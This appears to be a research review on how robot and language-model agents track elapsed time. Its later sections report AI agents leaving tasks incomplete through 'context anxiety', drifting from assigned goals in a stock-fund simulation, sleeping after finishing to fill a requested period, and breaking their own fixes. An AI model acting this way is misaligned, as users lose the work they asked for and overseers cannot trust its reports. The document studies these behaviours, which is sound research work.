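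Liang and colleagues call their design Temporal Flow Policy. Its memory is a list of numbers, and each number moves toward a target value by an amount that depends on the measured time since the last observation:

new value = k × old value + (1 − k) × target, with k = exp(−Δ/s)

Here Δ is the interval in seconds and s is a time constant that sets how quickly the number changes. With s = 5 seconds, for instance, the number covers about 2% of the remaining distance to its target in 0.1 seconds. If the target and time constant stay the same, two updates of 0.1 seconds have exactly the same effect as one of 0.2 seconds. The network computes the target and the time constant from its current input and its memory. After a cue, a number can drift slowly toward its target, so the distance it has drifted indicates how long ago the cue appeared.

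That property matters because the researchers trained every policy on observations exactly 0.1 seconds apart. The random cue separated the time since the cue from the time since the start of the episode, but 60 observations always took 6 seconds, so a policy could learn to count observations instead of seconds. The researchers then halved the observation rate without changing the task. The table shows success in the passage task for one of the two robot policies, averaged over three training runs.

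| Memory | 10 observations per second | 5 observations per second |
|---|---|---|
| GRU | 92% | 4% |
| GRU given the measured intervals | 90% | 5% |
| S4D given the measured intervals | 97% | 95% |
| Temporal Flow Policy | 97% | 97% |
| Temporal Flow Policy, told that every interval is 0.1 seconds | 97% | 1% |

The GRU, a common type of recurrent network, probably counted observations. At half the observation rate, a count of 60 to 90 takes 12 to 18 seconds, which is far too late. The success rates don't show when the GRU robots tried to cross, but the last row supports this explanation. Telling the policy that each 0.2-second interval lasted 0.1 seconds halves its clock speed, which made the robot cross late in the test described earlier.

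Giving the GRU the measured intervals did not help, most likely because they were always 0.1 seconds in training and it had nothing to learn from them. S4D, an older type of memory that also builds the interval length into its update, did almost as well as Temporal Flow Policy on this task. A designer who uses a GRU could instead try varying the observation rate during training.

When observations arrive at a constant rate, a probe cannot distinguish a memory that counts observations from one that tracks seconds. The earlier finding that a probe could read the time since the cue from Temporal Flow Policy's memory therefore does not settle which of the two that memory does. With the second robot policy, a probe that combined the GRU's memory with episode time had a typical error of 0.10 seconds, compared with 0.07 for Temporal Flow Policy, yet that GRU's success still fell from 90% to 5% at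 the lower rate.

The best test of whether a robot times from the cue or from the start of the episode would combine random cue times with altered clock speeds. If the cue comes at time τ and the robot waits w seconds by a clock running at α times the true speed, it should cross at τ + w/α when timing from the cue and at w/α when timing from the start of the episode. Crossing time plotted against τ should therefore have a slope of 1 in the first case and 0 in the second, at every clock speed.

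The cue times also have to vary by much more than the task's margin for error. With a 3-second crossing window, crossing at one fixed time can succeed in every episode if the cues all fall within 3 seconds of each other, but in only about a tenth of episodes if the cues are spread evenly over 30 seconds.

### What random timing leaves open

Moving an event to a new time also moves everything that occurs with it. If the lights flicker whenever the alarm sounds, an agent that responds to the lights will still show a slope of 1 between alarm time and response time, and will stay put in episodes without the alarm. The researcher has to present the sound and the flicker separately to find out which one triggers the behavior.

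Brecht and colleagues addressed two such possibilities by retraining two of the crows on a second task. They reversed the colors, making white the signal to call, in case the birds had been responding to something special about blue. They also added trials in which a turquoise square appeared and the crow earned food for staying silent. In one session, a crow called in only 5 of 193 such trials, so neither a change on the screen nor the prospect of food was enough to make it call.

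Something else in the environment may also predict the event's time. In an earlier experiment in the study on orientation repulsion, the start of another image helped predict when the target would appear, in addition to the intended timing cues. A simulator can create the same problem if it assigns one random alarm time to each room layout and reuses the layouts, because an agent that recognizes the room could predict when the alarm will sound. Drawing a new time in every episode, independently of everything else, prevents this.

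Results also apply only to the range of times tested. An agent that leaves at step 90 even without an alarm would seem to leave only in response to alarms if the test's alarms all came between steps 21 and 80. An episode with no alarm that runs to the time limit would reveal the departure at step 90, but not how the agent responds to an alarm at step 5. Researchers can test that with alarms outside the training range, using the controls for unfamiliar timing described in the last section.

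Random timing in training makes elapsed time a poor substitute for the event as a cue, but it does not guarantee that an agent will learn to use the event. An agent that can't learn to use it may perform worse, as happened when Zhang and An added many pauses to their robot's training. No-op starts and sticky actions provide even less assurance, because they can leave the event at the same point in the game's own schedule.

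A designer may want to keep some links between the event and the time. In *A neuronal correlate for time interval estimation in the crow's telencephalon* (2025), a cue tells crows to wait at least 1.5, 3 or 6 seconds before responding, and they are rewarded only if they do. Randomizing the required wait independently of the cue would destroy the task, though the researcher could still vary when the cue appears. Similarly, if a real alarm tends to sound late in the day, an agent trained with a flat hazard won't learn to be near the door by then.

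## Do language-model agents respond to the length of the session?

Some language-model agents do respond to session length, but they seem to respond mainly to their estimate of the time or space left. In the one study that tested length alone, it explained little. The evidence is weaker than it is for robots, because researchers can rarely move an event within a long session without changing much else.

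A language-model agent is a language model that acts through a harness, a program that runs the tools the model calls and adds the results to a written record of the session. Before each step, the model processes this record as tokens, which are words or parts of words. Its context window is the most tokens it can process at once.

### What plays the part of the clock

At least four quantities could serve as a clock:

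- the number of turns taken so far;
- the number of tokens used so far;
- the space left in the context window;
- the time left before a stated deadline.

The first two measure elapsed time and the last two measure remaining time. A model can count the turns in its record, but *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) points out that it has no internal clock. It has to infer how many seconds have passed from timestamps, tools or the amount of text.

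Some harnesses show the agent its budget. In *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026), the agent has a token budget and sees how many tokens remain after each step. In *BAGEN* (2026), a prompt lists the turns completed, the tokens used in each and the total allowed, and the model has to predict whether it can finish within the limit. The behavior of these agents should depend on the budget, because the limit is part of their task.

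In the alarm example, a designer can sound the alarm at step 20 instead of step 50 without changing the rest of the episode. This is much harder in a working session, because the events make the session longer. Every file a coding agent opens and every error it encounters adds text to the record. In a preliminary study, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko found that the number of visible events correlated with running time in two coding-agent harnesses, at 0.91 in Claude Code and 0.52 in Codex. If an agent starts to wrap up after its tenth error, we can't tell from an ordinary transcript whether it did so because of the errors or the length of the session.

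### Context anxiety

Cognition's *Rebuilding Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5* (2025) describes how Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved inside Devin, the company's programming agent. As the model neared the end of its context window by its own estimate, it summarized its progress, took shortcuts and left tasks incomplete, even when plenty of room remained. Cognition called this behavior "context anxiety".

The model consistently underestimated how many tokens it had left, and its wrong estimates were very precise. Its behavior also changed as the context window filled. It ran many tools in parallel early on, then became more cautious and wrote more notes for itself near the limit.

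Instructions at the start of the prompt did not stop the model from finishing early, so Cognition repeated them at the end, which worked well. The model also behaved normally when the company enabled a version with a 1-million-token context window but still capped usage at 200,000 tokens.

This is like moving the time limit in the alarm example without moving the alarm. After 150,000 tokens, a model that assumes a window of 200,000 tokens expects to have a quarter of it left, while one that assumes a million expects to have 85% left. The tokens used and the real cutoff are the same in both cases. If the number of tokens used had caused the early finishes, the larger window should not have helped. The fix therefore suggests that the model was responding to the limit it assumed.

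But this is only an informal observation. Cognition gives no figures for how often the model finished early before or after the change, and does not report running the same tasks with both windows. The larger-window version may also have differed in other ways. The problem was the model's inaccurate estimate of the remaining space, since wrapping up would have been sensible if the window had been nearly full.

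### Why a summary did not help but a fresh start did

In a 2026 engineering post about agents that build whole applications, Anthropic compares two ways of dealing with a full context window. Compaction replaces the earlier parts of the record with a summary, and the same agent continues. A context reset clears the window and starts a new agent with a handoff note on the state of the work and the next steps. Compaction alone was not enough for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to do well on long tasks, so Anthropic built its harness around resets.

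Anthropic explains that context anxiety can persist after compaction because the agent doesn't start fresh. This persistence would be surprising if the model responded only to how full its context window was, since compaction frees much of the space. The summary may have shown that the session was already long, or the remaining text may have included the model's own earlier remarks about running out of room. The success of resets doesn't show which explanation is right, because a reset can remove both cues.

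Resets also addressed models' loss of coherence as the context window filled. Some of the improvement may have come from that, so the improvement is only weak evidence about why the model finished early.

Anthropic's accounts of the next model, Claude Opus 4.5, differ slightly. Anthropic first wrote that the model "largely removed that behavior", which allowed the agents to work in one continuous session with automatic compaction. In a later post, *Scaling Managed Agents*, it wrote that "the behavior was gone" and the resets had become "dead weight". Neither post gives a measured rate, so it is safer to conclude only that the behavior weakened enough to make resets unnecessary. With the later Opus 4.6, Anthropic also stopped dividing the work into short sprints, but that change concerned the model's general ability to stay coherent.

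### Attempts to measure context anxiety

Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context*, gave six models the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle of moving a stack of disks between pegs. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 12 disks need 4,095. All the puzzles fit within the models' token limits. A panel of language models then searched the six models' written reasoning for statements that the task was too long or too complex to complete.

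The researchers counted a failure as anxiety-driven if the model gave up while citing such limits. These made up 73.4% of failures for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 66.3% for DeepSeek R1, but only 10.7% for Sonnet 4.5, the model Cognition had described. The low figure is compatible with Cognition's report, because a model given a single puzzle starts with a nearly empty context window, whereas Devin ended tasks prematurely when it was far into long sessions.

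Answers with such statements were correct 15 percentage points less often, after adjusting for the model and the number of disks. Among correct answers, those with such statements were about 2,300 tokens longer. Models overestimated their token use by 24% when they made these statements and underestimated it by 19% when they didn't.

These are only correlations, and a model may cite its limits because it is already struggling. The researchers asked for the token estimates after the models had answered, so the estimates can't show that a miscalculation came first. Varying a stated budget would have tested the believed limit directly, but the researchers didn't do this.

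Igbinedion and colleagues showed that training can change the behavior. They trained a smaller model on correct solutions that contained no statements of context anxiety, using only puzzles with even numbers of disks. On five-disk puzzles, the detected rate of context anxiety fell from 28% to 12%, and accuracy rose from 77% to 83%, a gain of only two puzzles in 30. A model trained on all the correct solutions, including those with such statements, scored 47%.

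Devoto, Vem and colleagues (2026), in *Letting Models Manage Their Own Context*, varied the token budget from 8,000 to 512,000. Their agents answered questions from a large set of documents or worked on machine-learning competitions. The agents could see how full their context was, replace parts of the record with summaries, and retrieve the originals later. They received a warning as they approached the limit.

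With a budget of 64,000 tokens, Claude Opus 5.5 usually gave its answer after the first warning, while GPT-6.1 Sol, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro mostly compacted the record and continued. Opus's behavior resembles that of Sonnet 4.5, but Opus may simply have had its answer ready. It also rarely compacted at all, doing so in 4% of tasks, compared with 42% to 53% for the others. The warning always comes when the context is nearly full, so these results don't show whether a model responds to the warning or to the space left. Sending the warning at half full in some sessions and omitting it in others would separate the two.

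Devoto and colleagues use "context anxiety" for a different behavior, compacting the record before it is necessary. They normally told the models to consider compacting only at 85% of the budget. The table shows the median fullness of the context at the first compaction.

| Model and budget | With the instruction | Without the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3, 128,000 tokens | about 84% | 29% |
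| DeepSeek V4 Pro, 256,000 tokens | 83% | 40% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, 128,000 tokens | almost never compacted | 16% |

One instruction moved the first compaction by tens of percentage points, so context fullness alone doesn't determine when these models act. Early compaction can also lower scores. At budgets of 128,000 tokens and above, Kimi and DeepSeek without the instruction scored about 8 points lower than when the harness handled compaction for them.

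The experiment varies the budget but doesn't hold the history fixed. A smaller budget leads to earlier summaries, and the harness deletes the oldest events if a request is too long. Agents with different budgets therefore soon have different records, and any difference in their behavior could come from the records instead of the budget.

### Does length alone make agents drift from their goals?

An agent may follow its instructions at the start of a long session and later stop. *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the length of the session causes this. The agents managed a simulated stock fund and were told to maximize profit until the fund held $5 billion, then switch to minimizing carbon emissions and sell the polluting stocks. They had to check the size of the fund themselves.

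The right policy is event-triggered, because the agent should switch when the fund crosses the threshold. The researchers set the crossing in advance to happen after a first phase of 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 steps, whatever the agent did. They measured drift through action, where the agent failed to put its available money into low-emission stocks, and drift through inaction, where it kept the polluting stocks it already held.

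Drift increased with the length of the first phase, but the amount varied widely between models. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 steps. Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed no drift through action in any of its 240 runs, and only slight drift through inaction in the hardest conditions.

A longer first phase adds tokens, turns and examples of the agent pursuing profit, and any of these could cause drift. To isolate the effect of token count, Arike and colleagues replaced the first phase with a single message that repeated one token until it was equally long. They then pressured the agents with emails and news articles that favored profit. Drift was much lower than under the same pressure with the real first phase, and it rose only slightly with length. Only Claude 3.5 Haiku's drift through inaction was not substantially lower.

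This is good evidence that the number of tokens is not the main cause, though it covers only the shorter sessions. The researchers left out the 64-step phase to save computation, so the longest filler averaged about 39,000 tokens. The filler was a single message, which removed the turns along with the history, so an agent that responded to the number of turns would also have drifted less.

In a second test, Arike and colleagues kept the user's messages but replaced the agent's replies and tool results with meaningless text. Drift rose with the number of meaningless replies, which suggests that agents copy the patterns in their history. But the number of turns rose too, so this test also can't rule out that agents respond to the number of turns. Models that drifted more with the real history also tended to drift more with the meaningless text, but most of these correlations were not statistically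 significant. Arike and colleagues call the evidence for copying only suggestive.

The design has two other weaknesses. The researchers ran each condition 20 times, but all the runs for a given agent continued from a single recorded first phase, so they are not independent histories. The researchers also reran any first phase that ended with less than 95% of the portfolio in profit-seeking stocks. This could have excluded agents that switched too early, so the study can detect only late switches. A run in which the fund never reached $5 billion would show whether an agent switches anyway.

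Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the simulation with newer models. After 30 steps of similar pressure, GPT-4o mini had drifted but the newer models had hardly drifted. They then had the newer models take over from a GPT-4o mini run that had drifted. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash usually continued its drift, while GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the assigned goal. Qwen and Gemini had hardly drifted in 30 steps of their own, so the content of the inherited record must have mattered, not just its length.

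In a version where the goal changed after a first phase, most models drifted more when that phase lasted 32 steps than when it lasted 16. Menon and colleagues suggest that context length may play a part. But a longer first phase also adds more examples of the old goal to the record and probably leaves more old stocks to sell. When models took over a 32-step history from GPT-4o mini, their typical error was to keep the old holdings while investing new money correctly. Separating the effect of length from these other differences would require a control such as the filler message.

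Some apparent drift came from unclear instructions. GPT-5-mini followed the goal consistently only when the prompt stated that the budget included stocks the fund already held.

### Deadlines measured in seconds

A deadline in seconds is harder for a language model to follow than a limit on turns, because its record doesn't automatically show the seconds passing. In *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues*, Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar (2026) had two copies of the same model negotiate a job contract within 240, 300 or 360 seconds. Each message used up time at 150 words per minute, and the agents knew this.

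Agents negotiated under a time limit. In the control condition, they were told the total time once, at the start. In the other condition, every message also showed the seconds left. GPT-5.1-chat-latest reached a deal in 12 of 300 negotiations in the control condition and 97 of 300 with the countdown. The offers were about equally good in both conditions, but agents with the countdown were much more likely to accept them.

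When the researchers replaced the time limit with a limit of five to nine turns, the same model reached a deal 98% to 100% of the time, so poor negotiating skill doesn't explain its failures under the time limit. The model could have estimated the elapsed time from the word count, since a typical control negotiation ran to 627 words, or about 250 seconds. Apparently it either didn't do this reliably or didn't act on the result.

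The countdown gives the time left, but it also repeatedly reminds the agent of the deadline. To separate these effects, Sehgal and colleagues replaced the number with a fixed line saying that the deadline was approaching and urging the agent to act. Agents made even more deals with this line than with the countdown. The line was the same on every turn, so it could not have helped them track the time. A higher rate of deals therefore does not by itself show that an agent is adjusting to the time left.

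In May 2026 the researchers added a fairer control that repeated the total time, but not the time left, on every turn. The table shows the percentage of negotiations that ended in a deal.

| What the agents were told | GPT-5.1-chat-latest | GPT-5-mini | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total time, once at the start | 2.3% | 19.0% | 40.0% |
| Total time, repeated each turn | 6.7% | 16.3% | 47.3% |
| Time left, each turn | 23.0% | 28.0% | 68.0% |

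Agents see a time limit as often with the reminder as with the countdown, yet the countdown did better by 12 to 21 points. Repetition alone doesn't explain the countdown's advantage, although a falling number may also seem more urgent than a constant one. A stronger test would be to show a false time left, as Liang and colleagues did with their robots' clocks. If agents with 200 seconds left accepted offers more readily when the display showed 40, they would be responding to the displayed time.

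In a separate batch, Sehgal and colleagues told the agents to work out the elapsed and remaining time before each action. This raised the deal rate of GPT-5.1-chat-latest from 1.7% to 35.7%, above the 23.7% it reached with the countdown. GPT-4.1's rate rose from 43.3% to 55.7%, while GPT-5-mini's fell from 16.3% to 14.3%. So an agent that ignores a deadline may still be able to track it when told to.

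The benefit of the countdown also varied across models, and it was statistically significant in five of the ten model configurations tested in the original experiment. Claude Sonnet 4.5 made almost no deals with or without the countdown, so we can learn little from its results about how it handles time.

### Working for a requested time

Ofengenden and Andriushchenko varied how long they told agents to work while keeping the task the same. They used 222 tasks, such as programming, answering science questions and editing documents, and added one instruction to work for the full period stated. Each agent did each task three times from a fresh start, with a different period each time. The longest period was typically 16 times the shortest. The agents could check the time, and the only hard deadline was a hidden cutoff at twice the task's longest period.

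The slope in the table shows how closely running time followed the request within the same task, on a logarithmic scale. A slope of 0 means the request made no difference, and a slope of 1 means running time rose in proportion to the request.

| Agent | Finished within 5% of the request | Slope | Increase in running time for a request 16 times longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 4% | 0.24 | 1.9 times |
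| GPT-5.6 Sol | 39% | 0.58 | 5.0 times |
| GPT-6 Astra | 63% | 0.90 | 12.1 times |

Fable usually took as long as the task needed, regardless of the time requested. Its slope was 0.77 on open-ended work, where there was always more to improve, and 0.16 on the other tasks. Astra kept to the requested time, as instructed. When the researchers swapped the two models' harnesses on a smaller set of tasks, most of the difference between the models remained.

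An agent can run for the requested time without working throughout. In 14 of the 158 Astra runs whose transcripts the researchers could classify, Astra appeared to finish the task and then explicitly slept. In those runs, the work apparently ended when the task was complete and the session ended when the time was up, a difference that running times alone would not reveal. In another 74 runs, Astra spent the end of the period rechecking its work. For nearly two thirds of tasks, each agent scored the same with the longest requested time as with the shortest.

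The agents relied heavily on visible signs of the time. When asked how long a completed run had taken, Sol was typically off by a factor of only 1.07. When timestamps and other time cues were removed from the record, Sol was off by a factor of 5.38, and Fable and Astra by about 2.6. Predicting how long a task would take was also difficult. Astra's forecasts were typically off by a factor of 2.9, although it missed requested times by a factor of only 1.18.

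These results come from one run for each combination of task and requested time, all with the same wording of the instruction. They show whether agents can follow a requested time, but not whether their behavior depends on time when nobody has asked for this.

Agents that aren't told how long to work can keep working after they have solved the task. *Termination Lag* (2026) reports that in successful coding runs, a median of 35% to 60% of the steps came after the first correct solution, depending on the setting. The agents spent most of these steps checking and exploring, and sometimes broke their own fix. They can't know that a solution is correct until they have checked it, so a passed test may be the event that stops them. Only 1% to 4% of the successful runs reached the step or context limit, so these limits rarely explain why the agents stopped.

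### Changing the stated limit and nothing else

The clearest test would keep the session record identical and change only what the agent is told about the time left. *Coopshift* (2026) comes close, using games in which players choose whether to cooperate. Models received the same payoffs, the same scripted record of earlier rounds and the same round number, 41. The prompt then stated either that this was the last round or that there was a 99% chance of another. Since the elapsed time and the history are fixed, a consistent difference in the choices must come from the statement about the future.

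The prospect of more rounds affected cooperation differently depending on the game and the model's training. In a public goods game, where players pay into a shared pot, it increased cooperation at an early stage of training but reduced it at a later one, so the average effect was small. Models therefore did not consistently cooperate less when the end was near.

A model may also respond to whether an episode has a fixed end but not to how close that end is. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), a 32-billion-parameter model cooperated more when the game had no fixed end than when it did. Yet even when the prompt identified the final round, the model almost always contributed its usual amount. The paper notes that larger models have defected in the last round in other tests, so this may be a limitation of smaller models.

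These tests involve choices in simple games, not long working sessions, but the same method could test context anxiety. A researcher could save a session after 150,000 tokens, with the task unfinished, then make two copies and tell the agent in each that a different amount of space remains. Two further sessions would separate the effect of tokens used from the effect of finishing the task, similar to the two-by-two design described earlier. The table shows what an agent would do next if it followed only one of the three cues.

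| Session | Follows task completion | Follows tokens used | Follows stated space left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfinished, 150,000 used, 50,000 left | continues | wraps up | wraps up |
| Unfinished, 150,000 used, 850,000 left | continues | wraps up | continues |
| Unfinished, 20,000 used, 50,000 left | continues | continues | wraps up |
| Finished, 20,000 used, 850,000 left | wraps up | continues | continues |

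The first two sessions have the same history, so comparing them would show whether the stated limit matters. Cognition made roughly this change when it enabled the larger window, but it did not match the histories or report how often the model finished early.
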